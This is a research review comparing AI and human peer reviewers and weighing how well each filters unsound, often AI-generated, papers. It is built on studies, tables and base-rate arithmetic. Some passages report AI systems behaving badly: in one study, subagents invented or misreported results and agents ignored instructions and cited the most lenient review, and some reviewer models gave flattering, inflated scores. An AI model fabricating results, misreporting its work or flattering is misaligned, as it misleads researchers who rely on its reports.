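Run logs can show a reviewer what the system did, but the reviewer must still decide whether those steps support the paper's claim. Huang and colleagues argue that better access to the steps does not guarantee a correct judgment about them. In the invented paper, the logs would show twenty settings and twenty test scores. A reviewer who did not know that picking the highest test score overstates how well the method works would think the search was thorough and miss the flaw.

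Yu and colleagues describe a similar problem in 4 of their 30 runs, where the code worked but the experiment was too small to show the method's advantage. In one case, simple networks beat U-Net, a well-known design for analysing images, which was the opposite of the original paper's main finding. Even with a complete and accurate log of such a run, a reviewer would have to know that U-Net's advantage depends on the scale of the experiment to reject the conclusion.

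Records can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested this with 74 faulty reports on small scientific computations. In 49 of them, the report, results file and run log did not match, and software that traced each number to its source caught all 49. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in all three places, and the software caught none of them.

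The language model GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 23 of those 25 after reading each case four times, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated 1 where the report gave 1,000. It also flagged 12 of the 74 correct reports, though 8 of those flags pointed to real defects that Dong had introduced by accident. These programs were short enough for a model to work through on its own, but it could not check hours of neural-network training that way. A reviewer who doubted such a result would have to rerun the code.

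## Are human reviewers better at catching bad research?

The best current models probably find more errors in a paper than a human reviewer does, but hardly any study shows which is better at rejecting unsound work. In one test on medical papers, the best model found 96% of the planted errors, while human reviewers had found 27% in an earlier experiment. Most other comparisons rate the quality of the reviewers' comments, and they use papers written by people.

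### The same errors for people and models

In a 2008 study, 607 reviewers assessed three articles about clinical trials without knowing that the articles contained deliberate errors in method, such as a faulty procedure for randomly assigning patients. The reviewers found 27% of the errors. In 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California gave the same articles to 15 language models. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%, and the weakest model found more than half, according to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report on the team's preprint.

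This appears to be the only comparison of people and models on the same known errors. It also covers flaws in experimental design, which the other error-finding tests mostly left out.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human reviewers, because nobody asked them to list every error. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, objected that a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw can recommend rejection and stop reading, while a language model keeps checking for errors. A reviewer who found three of a paper's ten errors, including one that invalidated its main result, would have a detection rate of only 30% but would be right to reject the paper.

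Journals also usually rely on more than one reviewer. If each had an independent 27% chance of spotting any given error, two reviewers would together find 47% of errors (1 − 0.73²), and three would find 61%. It would take about ten to reach 96%. Real panels would probably do worse, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

The models had the advantage of current clinical trial guidelines, some of which did not exist in 2008. Their training data may also have included the old articles or discussions of them. But detection reached 99% in a further test on 58 trials published in 2026, so memorization is unlikely to explain much of the result.

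A more serious limitation is that these detection rates do not count false alarms, so a model that flags nearly everything, as Gemma 3 did in Thelwall's test, could also have a high detection rate. A model that finds an error may also still give the paper a high score. The detection rates are strong evidence that current models can find more methodological errors than a typical reviewer reports, but they do not show that the models would make better decisions about which papers to accept.

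### What experts think of the criticisms

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the May 2026 study of reviews of Nature-family papers, makes false alarms easier to assess. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. They called a criticism "fully positive" if it was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence.

The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They could open supplementary files and any submitted code. They could also search the literature, except for the publisher's site, where they might have found the published reviews. For each paper, the scientists also picked the best and worst of the journal's own reviewers, of whom there were usually three.

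| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were fully positive |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more often important. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2 at least as good as the top-rated human in 48.6% of cases, and the other two models in just over 30%. This is a good result for GPT-5.2, because the top-rated human was the best of about three reviewers.

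The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while people had no limit, so these percentages don't show how many good points each made. In total, the top-rated human reviewers received 544 fully positive ratings and GPT-5.2 received 259. The humans therefore made about twice as many good points, along with many more weak ones.

The limit probably explains part of that difference. In a later test, GPT-5.4 raised 27% of the human reviewers' good points when the limit was 5 and 42% when it was 15. Its precision stayed at about 95%, though another AI model made those judgements.

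In their comments, the scientists complained most often that the AI reviewers lacked knowledge of what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis, but the expert replied that CERN, the European physics laboratory, keeps such material internal and does not expect authors to release it. Models also reported that things were missing when they were in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 said that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias in climate models, but the methods section described a correction for that bias.

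The models were most useful for laborious checks, such as testing statistical assumptions and reading code. One expert was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared a paper's equations with its code, and admitted that they rarely do this because it takes so long. Such checks could matter a great deal for AI-generated research, because some of its faults are visible only in the code or run logs.

However, journals eventually published all 82 papers, so the study can show whether a reviewer makes good criticisms of publishable work, but not whether the reviewer would recognise a paper that nobody should publish.

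### AI reviews against well-paid experts

King and Worthington (2026) make the strongest claim for AI reviewers. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, they report that AI reviews now beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. The Harvard University working paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

The study used 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before authors submit them to a journal. The manuscripts ranged from statistical studies to purely qualitative ones. In a survey, 88% of the 74 authors who responded rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

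Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed every manuscript in two ways. In one, it had only the anonymised manuscript and the human reviewers' instructions. In the other, it had a prompt written for the task and could search the web.

The main judge, GPT-5.5, compared the human review and the AI review of each paper without being told which was which. It ranked the two overall and in up to seven areas, including methods, weaknesses and sources, and scored each from 0 to 10. Models sometimes favour whichever text comes first, so GPT-5.5 judged every pair in both orders, and a review won only if it ranked higher both times. King and Worthington show that the AI review won overall in every pair, and in at least 87% of pairs in each area.

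*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) also reports that three former journal editors judged ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews without knowing that one review in each pair came from a model. They preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. Their verdict is stronger evidence than GPT-5.5's because models can favour text by other models, but ten pairs is a small sample.

In *The Machine Starts*, Musgrave objects that the judges ranked the reviews without access to the papers, so they may have rewarded form over substance. A confident, well-organised review can look better than a rough one even if it misreads the paper.

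In King and Worthington's study, the AI reviews kept their lead when the human reviews were rewritten in the AI's style, and when only reviews of similar length were compared. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that in a later check, GPT-5.5 also had the full manuscript and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. Style alone is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's preference, but editors might have chosen differently after reading the papers.

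King and Worthington also found that the AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. In the Nature-family study, by contrast, AI reviewers were wrong more often than the top-rated human. The choice of human benchmark may explain part of the difference. The top-rated reviewers' criticisms were incorrect 7.7% of the time, compared with 20.9% for the lowest-rated, and GPT-5.2's 13.8% was about midway between them. Claude Opus 4.8 is also newer than the three models in that study. And checking a claim against a manuscript will expose a misreading, but may miss a demand that specialists would consider unreasonable.

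King directs the institute that runs rapidPeer, so the authors had reason to hope for a different result. He told Times Higher Education, in *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, that they had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing.

The main limitation here is that RapidPeer tells its reviewers to help the author revise and not to focus on whether a paper meets a journal's standard. None of the manuscripts contained planted errors, and nobody counted how many real errors each review found. The results are good evidence that AI can write better feedback than experts do, but they don't show much about which would be better at screening out flawed papers.

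### The AAAI trial and two journals

The AAAI conference tried AI reviews on a much larger scale, using a system built on GPT-5 to review its 2026 submissions. Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses about the human and AI reviews. Respondents rated how much they agreed with statements about a review, from −2 to 2.

AI reviews had better average ratings on six of nine criteria. Their largest leads were 0.67 points for identifying technical errors and 0.61 for raising points the respondent had not considered. They did worse on the other three, as respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), make technical errors of their own (0.22) and offer wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

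AAAI labelled the AI reviews, so respondents knew which ones they were rating. The mix of respondents may also have affected the averages. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and they favoured AI reviews more strongly than the reviewers and chairs did. An author has reason to resent a human reviewer who has just given their paper a low score, but the AI reviews contained no scores.

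About 47% of the reviewers and chairs agreed that the AI review had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

Biswas and colleagues planted 783 weaknesses in papers to test the AAAI system. It found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single request for a review. The system found 76% of the correctness errors but only 45% of the weaknesses in a paper's significance. No humans reviewed the altered papers, so these figures cannot show whether the system does better than a human reviewer.

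King and Worthington cite two smaller journal studies that reached opposite results. In one, human reviewers of 119 articles at the medical journal *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which reviews came from AI. They rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria. Both results could be right, because an editor may rate a clear, well-organised review highly even if it makes fewer specific points. Neither study shows which reviewers would have stopped more unsound papers.

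### How human review fails

Human reviewers are an inconsistent benchmark. In the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, two committees reviewed the same set of papers, about 10% of submissions, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (50.6%, compared with 49.5% in a similar experiment in 2014).

If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, each would reject about 75% of the papers the other accepted. The real committees rejected about 50%, which is only a third of the way from chance to full agreement. Much of the disagreement may concern sound papers of middling interest, though, so the experiment does not show that unsound papers get through half the time.

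Human committees are strict largely because the conference accepts a limited share of papers. In 2021, one committee accepted only 17% of the papers the other rejected, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers ICLR rejected. But a committee that chose a quarter of papers at random would accept only 25% of the other's rejections. An AI reviewer with the same quota would also be much stricter.

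When human reviewers miss fabricated citations, the failure is easier to verify than some others. GPTZero, a company that detects AI-generated text, checked 4,841 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 and found at least 100 fabricated citations across 51 of them. One paper credited a source to "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another contained 15 invented citations. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*.

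The count calls for some caution because GPTZero sells a citation checker and used the analysis to promote it. When Biswas and colleagues ran the tool on 1,356 citations in their AI reviews, it labelled two as fake. Both sources existed, and the only error was a wrong venue in one of the citations. However, GPTZero describes the NeurIPS cases as confirmed, and any reader could see that some are fake.

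The 51 papers are about 1% of those checked. A fake citation is a sign of carelessness but does not make a paper's main result wrong, and it is impossible to tell from accepted papers alone how many similar ones the reviewers rejected. Still, these cases show that reviewers often don't check references, which software can do with little effort.

Errors in the body of accepted papers are more common. An AI tool found an average of 3.8 objective errors per NeurIPS paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025, according to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*. Many of these errors are minor, and the tool can be wrong, but many checkable mistakes evidently get through human review.

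### Useful comments and generous scores

Most of these studies did not ask the AI reviewer for a verdict, so their results conflict less than they seem to with the evidence that AI reviewers are lenient.

| Comparison | Papers | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical-trial test, reported by Geekweek | 3 articles with planted errors | Share of errors found |
| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | 82 papers that journals later published | Experts' ratings of each criticism |
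| King and Worthington | 124 drafts | Which review judges preferred |
| Biswas and colleagues | Submissions to AAAI | Survey ratings of reviews |
| *BMJ Open* study | 119 articles | Detail and variety of points |
| Cardiology study | 40 manuscripts | Editors' ratings of reviews |

People at AAAI rated GPT-5's comments above human ones on most criteria, but GPT-5 scored ICLR 2026 papers about 2.5 points higher than human reviewers did. It was also lenient in an experiment described in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). Six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 conference on language processing. GPT-5 and o3 accepted nearly two-thirds of them, and four older models accepted almost all.

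Verma contrasts this with the conference's acceptance rate of under 25%, but that rate covers all submissions, and the 137 papers may have included a larger share of accepted ones. The result for the four older models is hard to explain that way because they accepted nearly every paper.

Deciding whether to reject a paper requires judging which of its faults are fatal. This is a different skill from writing good comments, and AI reviewers seem to be weak at it. In the Nature-family study, 100 of the 260 comments about AI weaknesses were about reviewers not knowing a field's norms or making demands that were too harsh or out of scope. At AAAI, the most common complaint was poor judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. An editor who gets used to discounting long lists of minor objections could also discount a serious one.

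Human scores still predict conference decisions somewhat better than AI scores do. Their lead at ICLR 2026 remained when Baumann and colleagues compared only papers with at least two human and two AI reviews, which makes it less likely that the lead came from averaging more human scores. However, the chairs had read the human scores before deciding, so those scores may have influenced the decisions.

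None of the comparisons in the table used papers written by an AI research system. Expert verdicts on such papers come from separate studies. An AI reviewer of these papers may miss the same faults as the system that wrote them. In the Nature-family study, criticisms by two different AI reviewers matched in 21% of pairs, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. If AI reviewers also miss the same faults as each other, adding more of them will help less than adding more people who look for different things.

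The reviews a journal receives today are no longer a purely human baseline for judging AI reviewers, because some of them also involve AI. At *Organization Science*, a management journal, the share is more than 30%, according to an analysis by the journal's editors reported in WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026). Those reviews focus more on theory and less on data, which makes them less suited to catching unsound work. However, the analysis relies on a detector of AI-generated text, and reviewers who were already less careful may be more likely to use AI.

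## How do AI-generated papers fare with AI reviewers and with human experts?

Human experts have judged most of the AI-generated papers in these studies to be weak. Depending on the model, AI reviewers range from similarly harsh to far too generous on such papers. Direct comparisons are few and small. The largest covers 79 papers from a 2025 conference. On a scale of 1 to 6, GPT-5's scores differed from a human expert's by an average of 0.91 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 2.73.

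### Three AI reviewers with the same instructions

Agents4Science was an online conference in October 2025 at which every paper had to have an AI system as its main author, though people could be co-authors. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, describe how they organised it. Authors reported that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage for 23% of the submissions, and at least half at every stage for 57%.

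GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each reviewed all 253 complete submissions, using the same prompt and the NeurIPS guidelines. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4.0 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then weighed both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers.

| AI reviewer | Average score, all papers | Average distance from the human expert's score, 79 papers |
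|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

All three models got the same papers and prompt, so the gap of almost two points between GPT-5 and Gemini comes from the models themselves.

The organisers had tried to calibrate the AI reviewers beforehand by running them on ICLR papers from 2022 and 2025 and refining the prompt to make their scores correlate as closely as possible with the human ones. But correlation does not depend on the overall level of the scores, so tuning for it does not protect against leniency.

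Averaging the AI scores did not solve the problem either. A paper with a 3 from GPT-5, a 3 from Claude and a 6 from Gemini would average 4.0 and go forward, although a 3 means "borderline reject" on the NeurIPS scale. The human experts seem to have rated the 79 papers below the AI average. Gemini could not give more than 6, and its scores differed from the experts' by 2.73 points on average. If it rarely scored a paper below the human expert, the experts' average was at most about 3.3.

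GPT-5 was the strictest of the three models here but much more generous than human reviewers in the test by Fichtl and colleagues. The Agents4Science papers may have been weaker, and the prompts differed, so a model that is lenient in one setting can be strict in another.

No human expert read the 174 papers that the AI reviewers turned away. The conference therefore cannot show how many good papers they rejected.

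### What the reviewers noticed

The AI reviewers caught contradictions within papers. All three noticed that one paper's abstract did not match its content, and one pointed out that the paper made conflicting claims about which biomarker best predicted patients' outcomes. In another paper, an AI reviewer found a statistic given as 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in a table. The organisers chose these examples and did not count how many errors the reviewers missed.

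Gemini's reviews also tended to be flattering. One called a paper on generating human-like text "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless". The human expert noticed that the analysis did not fully cover the paper's three datasets, which Gemini did not point out, and suspected that the authors had either not finished the experiments or shown only the positive results.

Not every expert was critical. An economics professor called a paper on simulated job markets "really interesting" and thought its results were well supported. The organisers said a more common reservation was that some papers were technically correct but not creative.

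A separate program searched the web for every reference in the 253 papers. It found matches for all the references in only 111 papers (44%). Some of the references it couldn't match may exist but be hard to find.

Papers by the most autonomous systems did somewhat worse. Judging by the published percentages, the conference accepted about 7 of the 59 papers produced almost entirely by AI (12%) and about 41 of the other 194 (21%). The organisers suggest that better work tended to involve more human help. That is plausible, but the difference could be due to chance, and the authors reported the AI's share of the work themselves.

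### Does a rising score mean better papers?

Yamada and colleagues used their Automated Reviewer to score papers that The AI Scientist had written with older and newer language models. Papers from newer models scored higher, and those from recent models came close to the borderline for a conference workshop. Scores also rose when The AI Scientist could use more computation on each paper. The team concludes that the papers are getting better and will keep improving as models do.

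The trend is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001), but the p-value doesn't show what the scores measure. Newer models are better at both writing and coding, and better writing alone can raise scores from AI reviewers. The Automated Reviewer is also not given the code, and the team had validated it only on human-written papers.

Some of the rise probably reflects better research, since a system that makes fewer coding errors can complete more of its experiments, but the scores cannot show how much.

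Humans have reviewed far fewer of the system's papers. The team submitted three to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results and ideas that had not worked, with the organisers' permission. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) first reported that one of the three, which described a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, placing it in the top 45% of submissions. The team withdrew it, as agreed in advance, but the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise. The other two papers did not meet the bar for acceptance.

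One success in three is a modest result at a workshop that accepted 70% of its submissions. Three papers with a 70% chance each would produce at least one acceptance 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³) and about two on average. The team had also picked the most promising ideas, experiments and write-ups by hand, so the three papers were better than the system's typical output. In its own review, the team judged that one of the papers met the standard of a workshop and none met that of the main conference. The team says the system's common failures include underdeveloped ideas, faulty implementations, a lack of methodological rigour and inaccurate citations.

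These verdicts show roughly how good three papers from one version of the system were, but not whether its papers are improving. Testing that would require people to score papers from older and newer versions without knowing which was which.

*CycleResearcher* (2024) reports that experts using ICLR's guidelines gave papers by The AI Scientist an average of 3.6 out of 10 and papers by CycleResearcher 4.8. Real ICLR 2024 submissions had averaged 5.5. People can therefore see differences between AI research systems, at least between early ones.

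Some evidence also suggests that AI scores loosely follow developers' preferences. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) used DeepReviewer, a small model trained on peer reviews, to score papers from a system that builds on an existing paper. The papers the developers selected scored higher on average than the system's full output, but they were not always the highest-scoring ones.

### Two papers graded by specialists

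In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had researchers grade AI-written papers on questions the researchers had spent months studying. A workshop reviewer, by contrast, may spend only a few hours on a paper and know little about its exact topic. The questions were the central ones from two papers that the researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so the AI could not look up the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write its own paper on each question.

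The original authors rejected both papers, giving one a 2 ("reject") and the other a 1 ("strong reject") on a scale of 1 to 6.

The first question was whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The agent tested five traits that appeared hand-picked, and its results did not hold when it expanded the list to ten. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait and measured the trait largely by counting words associated with it. David Africa, one of the original authors, objected that this measure was potentially circular, because a model could pick up the vocabulary without changing more deeply.

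The second question was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data when nobody yet knows the correct answers. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent also proposed a detector that Nguyen considered a copy of earlier work. The detector beat two rival methods on artificial changes to the data, but its AUC fell from 0.76 on those changes to 0.60 on real ones (0.5 is equivalent to guessing).

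Both experts were impressed by the literature reviews and by how the agents had run hundreds of hours of experiments. They also thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

### How the agents used their reviews

While the agents worked, a separate copy of Opus 4.8 reviewed their successive drafts, seeing only the PDF and a NeurIPS review form. The agents could also use three outside reviewing tools. The Opus reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any round.

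Opus 4.8 often made the same criticisms as the experts. It called the personality traits "hand-picked", and it objected that six failed statistics did not establish that the model's internals offered no advantage. The second objection is to a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. The early-2025 models tested by Dycke and Gurevych did not react measurably to this kind of flaw, but Opus 4.8, a newer model, caught it here.

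The AI reviewer mostly returned a "weak reject", which was milder than the experts' verdicts, and it listed the most damaging faults alongside many minor ones. The agents treated all the faults as similarly important and responded to basic objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.

One of the outside tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave that recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports, although the other tools' reviews were far more negative. An AI research system that can consult several reviewers may therefore rely on the most lenient one.

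Kirgis and colleagues found other failures in the agents' records. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, never started over, and left more than half of their model budget unspent. They also ignored instructions, including the page limit. The team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Subagents had invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case.

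Another run on the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems, so they are less likely to be specific to Opus or the software around it.

Two papers are too few to estimate how often current agents fail. The experts also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches to the questions. Some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon rapidly improve itself, which the team acknowledges as a possible bias. The team released the reviews so that others could judge for themselves, and the specific objections to the experiments are hard to attribute to bias.

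The study provides less evidence about whether the AI reviewers were accurate. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have appeared just as accurate as one that recognised their faults.

### Do AI reviewers favour AI-written papers?

AI reviewers might also score AI-generated papers highly because they prefer text like their own. The two main studies of this question have conflicting results.

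In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference with 100 real ICLR papers and 100 AI-written papers on matching topics. DeepSeek models wrote the AI papers, and DeepSeek-R1 reviewed both sets.

| | Papers by people | Papers by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 10 | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Scored higher than the matching paper | 26% | 66% |
| Accepted at a threshold of 6 | 49% | 78% |

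The average scores are only about 0.3 points apart, but the acceptance threshold lies between them, which led to a large difference in acceptances. Other models used as reviewers, including GPT-4o, also preferred the AI papers.

The system that wrote the papers predicted its results instead of running the experiments, so none of the 100 papers had real evidence for its claims. The 78% is therefore a false pass rate, and all of the papers had passed after at most two rounds of revision. A reviewer could hardly have known from the text that the results were invented, but a filter that relied on this reviewer would have let every paper through.

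People judged the 15 pairs whose scores from the AI reviewer differed most. They preferred the human-written paper in 57% of judgements and the AI-written one in 33%, which is consistent with 17 and 10 out of 30 judgements. That difference is too small to show that people prefer human-written papers, but the result does show that they did not share the AI reviewer's strong preference.

The study does not establish that the preference was for AI writing, since invented results can be neater than real ones and a reviewer may have rewarded that. Li, Gu and colleagues tested this more directly by having a model rephrase human-written papers without changing their content. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 when the model rephrased 40% of the text. Regression to the mean may explain part of the rise, because these papers started below the average for all the human-written ones, but scores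 also increased with the share of text rephrased.

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) looked for the same preference in more than 125,000 pairs of real papers and reviews from three conferences. They used word frequencies to identify papers and reviews written with AI help. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviewers scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than other reviewers did, but scored other papers only 0.25 points higher, which looks like favouritism.

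Most of the difference disappeared when reviews of the same paper were compared. Among 10,945 papers with both kinds of review, AI-assisted reviewers scored AI-assisted papers 0.34 points higher than other reviewers did, and scored the remaining papers 0.24 points higher. The gap between these two increases was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). AI-assisted papers were more often weak, and AI-assisted reviewers were more generous to weak papers, whether or not the papers were AI-assisted. One analysis still found some favouritism towards papers of middling quality, but the comparison of reviews of the same paper did not confirm it.

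The same effect appeared stronger when GPT-4o wrote the reviews alone. It scored AI-assisted ICLR papers 2.25 points higher than human reviewers did, and other papers 1.62 points higher. But GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or 7, so it would seem to favour any group that human reviewers scored low. Human reviewers gave AI-assisted papers an average of 4.15 and the others 5.12, so a reviewer that gave every paper 6.5 would exceed those scores by 2.35 and 1.38 points without favouring either group. Among accepted papers, the gap between the two groups disappeared.

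The results from Sharma and colleagues are better evidence than the simulation about papers that people submit to conferences, and they suggest that general leniency matters more than a preference for AI-written text. However, their AI-assisted papers were still mostly human research, whereas AI wrote each entire paper in the simulation. Neither study tested a model released in 2026, so it remains uncertain whether current AI reviewers favour fully AI-generated papers.

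The cause of a reviewer's leniency makes little immediate difference to which papers pass. If AI-generated papers are weaker on average, a reviewer that is lenient towards all weak papers will help them most.

### Experts and an AI judge on the same reports

A small test in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compared AI and expert verdicts on reports that an automated research system wrote. Fifty people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI each compared one pair of reports without knowing which method had produced them. Five people judged each of the ten pairs. A language model judged the same pairs by the same criteria.

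The AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs. Because the experts were so divided, a judge that always matched the majority would have agreed with individual experts only 72% to 78% of the time, so 68% is a good result. The sample is small, though, and the 95% interval runs from 54% to 80%.

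These participants were also less specialised than the researchers who graded the two papers for Kirgis and colleagues. The participants' low agreement may mean that the reports were hard to tell apart, or that the participants did not know the topics well enough.

Choosing the better of two reports is also easier than deciding whether either is sound. An AI judge could rank every pair as the experts did and still pass both reports when neither is sound.

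## What happens when a lenient filter faces a large volume of AI-generated research?

A lenient filter passes mostly unsound papers when few of the papers it receives are sound. In the illustrative example below, only 18% of the passing papers are sound. Adding AI reviewers helps less than adding independent ones would, because AI reviewers miss some of the same errors. Generating many papers and keeping the highest-scoring one also does little to improve quality if the scores only weakly reflect it.

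### The effect of the base rate

Suppose that AI research systems produce 1,000 papers and that 100 of them are sound. A lenient reviewer passes 80% of the sound papers and 40% of the unsound ones, while a strict reviewer passes 60% and 5%. These rates are illustrative.

| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound papers that pass (of 100) | 80 | 60 |
| Unsound papers that pass (of 900) | 360 | 45 |
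| All papers that pass | 440 | 105 |
| Share of passing papers that are sound | 18% | 57% |

The strict reviewer rejects 20 more sound papers than the lenient one, but also 315 more unsound ones. A false pass rate of 40% is within the range measured for older models. Three OpenAI models from April 2025 accepted 32% to 67% of papers with invented results, though stricter 2026 models may pass far fewer.

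The most important property of a reviewer is how much more often it passes a sound paper than an unsound one. The odds that a passing paper is sound equal the starting odds multiplied by that ratio. The ratio is 2 for the lenient reviewer (80/40) and 12 for the strict one (60/5), so starting odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9 with the lenient reviewer and 12 to 9 with the strict one. At these starting odds, a reviewer needs a ratio of at least 9 for at least half of the passing papers to be sound.

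| Base rate (share of arriving papers that are sound) | Share sound after lenient reviewer | Share sound after strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% | 57% |
| 30% | 46% | 84% |
| 50% | 67% | 92% |

A filter that worked tolerably for human papers can fail on AI-generated ones even if it still passes the same share of sound papers and the same share of flawed ones. If a venue receives 1,000 papers, half of them sound, a lenient reviewer that passes 80% of the sound papers and 40% of the flawed ones will pass 600, of which 67% are sound. If 9,000 AI-generated papers then arrive and only 5% of those are sound, the same reviewer will pass 4,380 papers in total, of which 17% are sound.

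Resubmission makes this worse, and an AI research system can resubmit with almost no effort. If authors can submit a rejected paper twice more, and the reviewer's errors are independent each time, 78% of unsound papers eventually get past the lenient reviewer (1 − 0.6³). In the original example, the share of passing papers that are sound would fall from 18% to 12%.

### Adding more reviewers

Now suppose three lenient reviewers must all approve a paper. If their errors are independent, 51% of the sound papers pass (0.8³) and 6.4% of the unsound ones (0.4³). That leaves about 51 sound and 58 unsound papers, so 47% of the passing papers are sound. If all three always reach the same verdict, the share stays at 18%, the same as with one reviewer.

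Real reviewers probably fall between these extremes. In a simple model, the three reviewers give identical verdicts on some fraction of the papers and independent verdicts on the rest. That fraction equals the correlation between any two reviewers' verdicts, calculated separately for sound and unsound papers.

| Correlation between verdicts | Sound papers that pass | Unsound papers that pass | Share sound |
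|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 58 | 47% |
| 0.2 | 57 | 118 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 66 | 209 | 24% |
| 1 | 80 | 360 | 18% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 removes half of the improvement.

The voting rule also matters. If a paper needs two approvals out of three, independent reviewers pass 90 sound papers and 317 unsound ones, so only 22% of the papers that pass are sound. Majority voting works well when each reviewer is usually right about both kinds of paper, but these reviewers approve 40% of unsound papers.

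An AI editor that weighs the reviews may not add an independent check either. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 165 ICLR 2026 submissions. When the models acted as editors, their decisions exactly matched the decisions you would get by averaging the reviewers' scores.

### How similar are AI reviews?

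Baumann and colleagues measured how similar reviews are by converting each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and wording. On a scale where 1 is the closest possible match, reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.81 when written by people and 0.88 when written by GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap was wider when they compared only the weaknesses and questions (0.66 for people and 0.84 for the models), so similar summaries of the paper don't fully explain it.

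The models also reused phrases across reviews of different papers. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in 22% of its 60 reviews, while no phrase of six or more words appeared in even 1% of a sample of ICLR reviews that people wrote or helped write.

Some of this similarity comes from the set-up, since both models had to follow the same prompt and detailed format. The difference was much smaller among reviews that ICLR received. Fully AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for other reviews.

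Embeddings also mix style with substance, but studies that compare the criticisms themselves still find more agreement among AI reviewers than among human ones. In the Nature-family study, AI reviewers' criticisms matched each other far more often than human reviewers' did. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that language models tended to name the same limitations of cancer research papers, whereas experts named different, complementary ones.

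If two reviewers raise the same points, the second adds little, though both may have noticed the same real fault.

### Correlated scores and correlated errors

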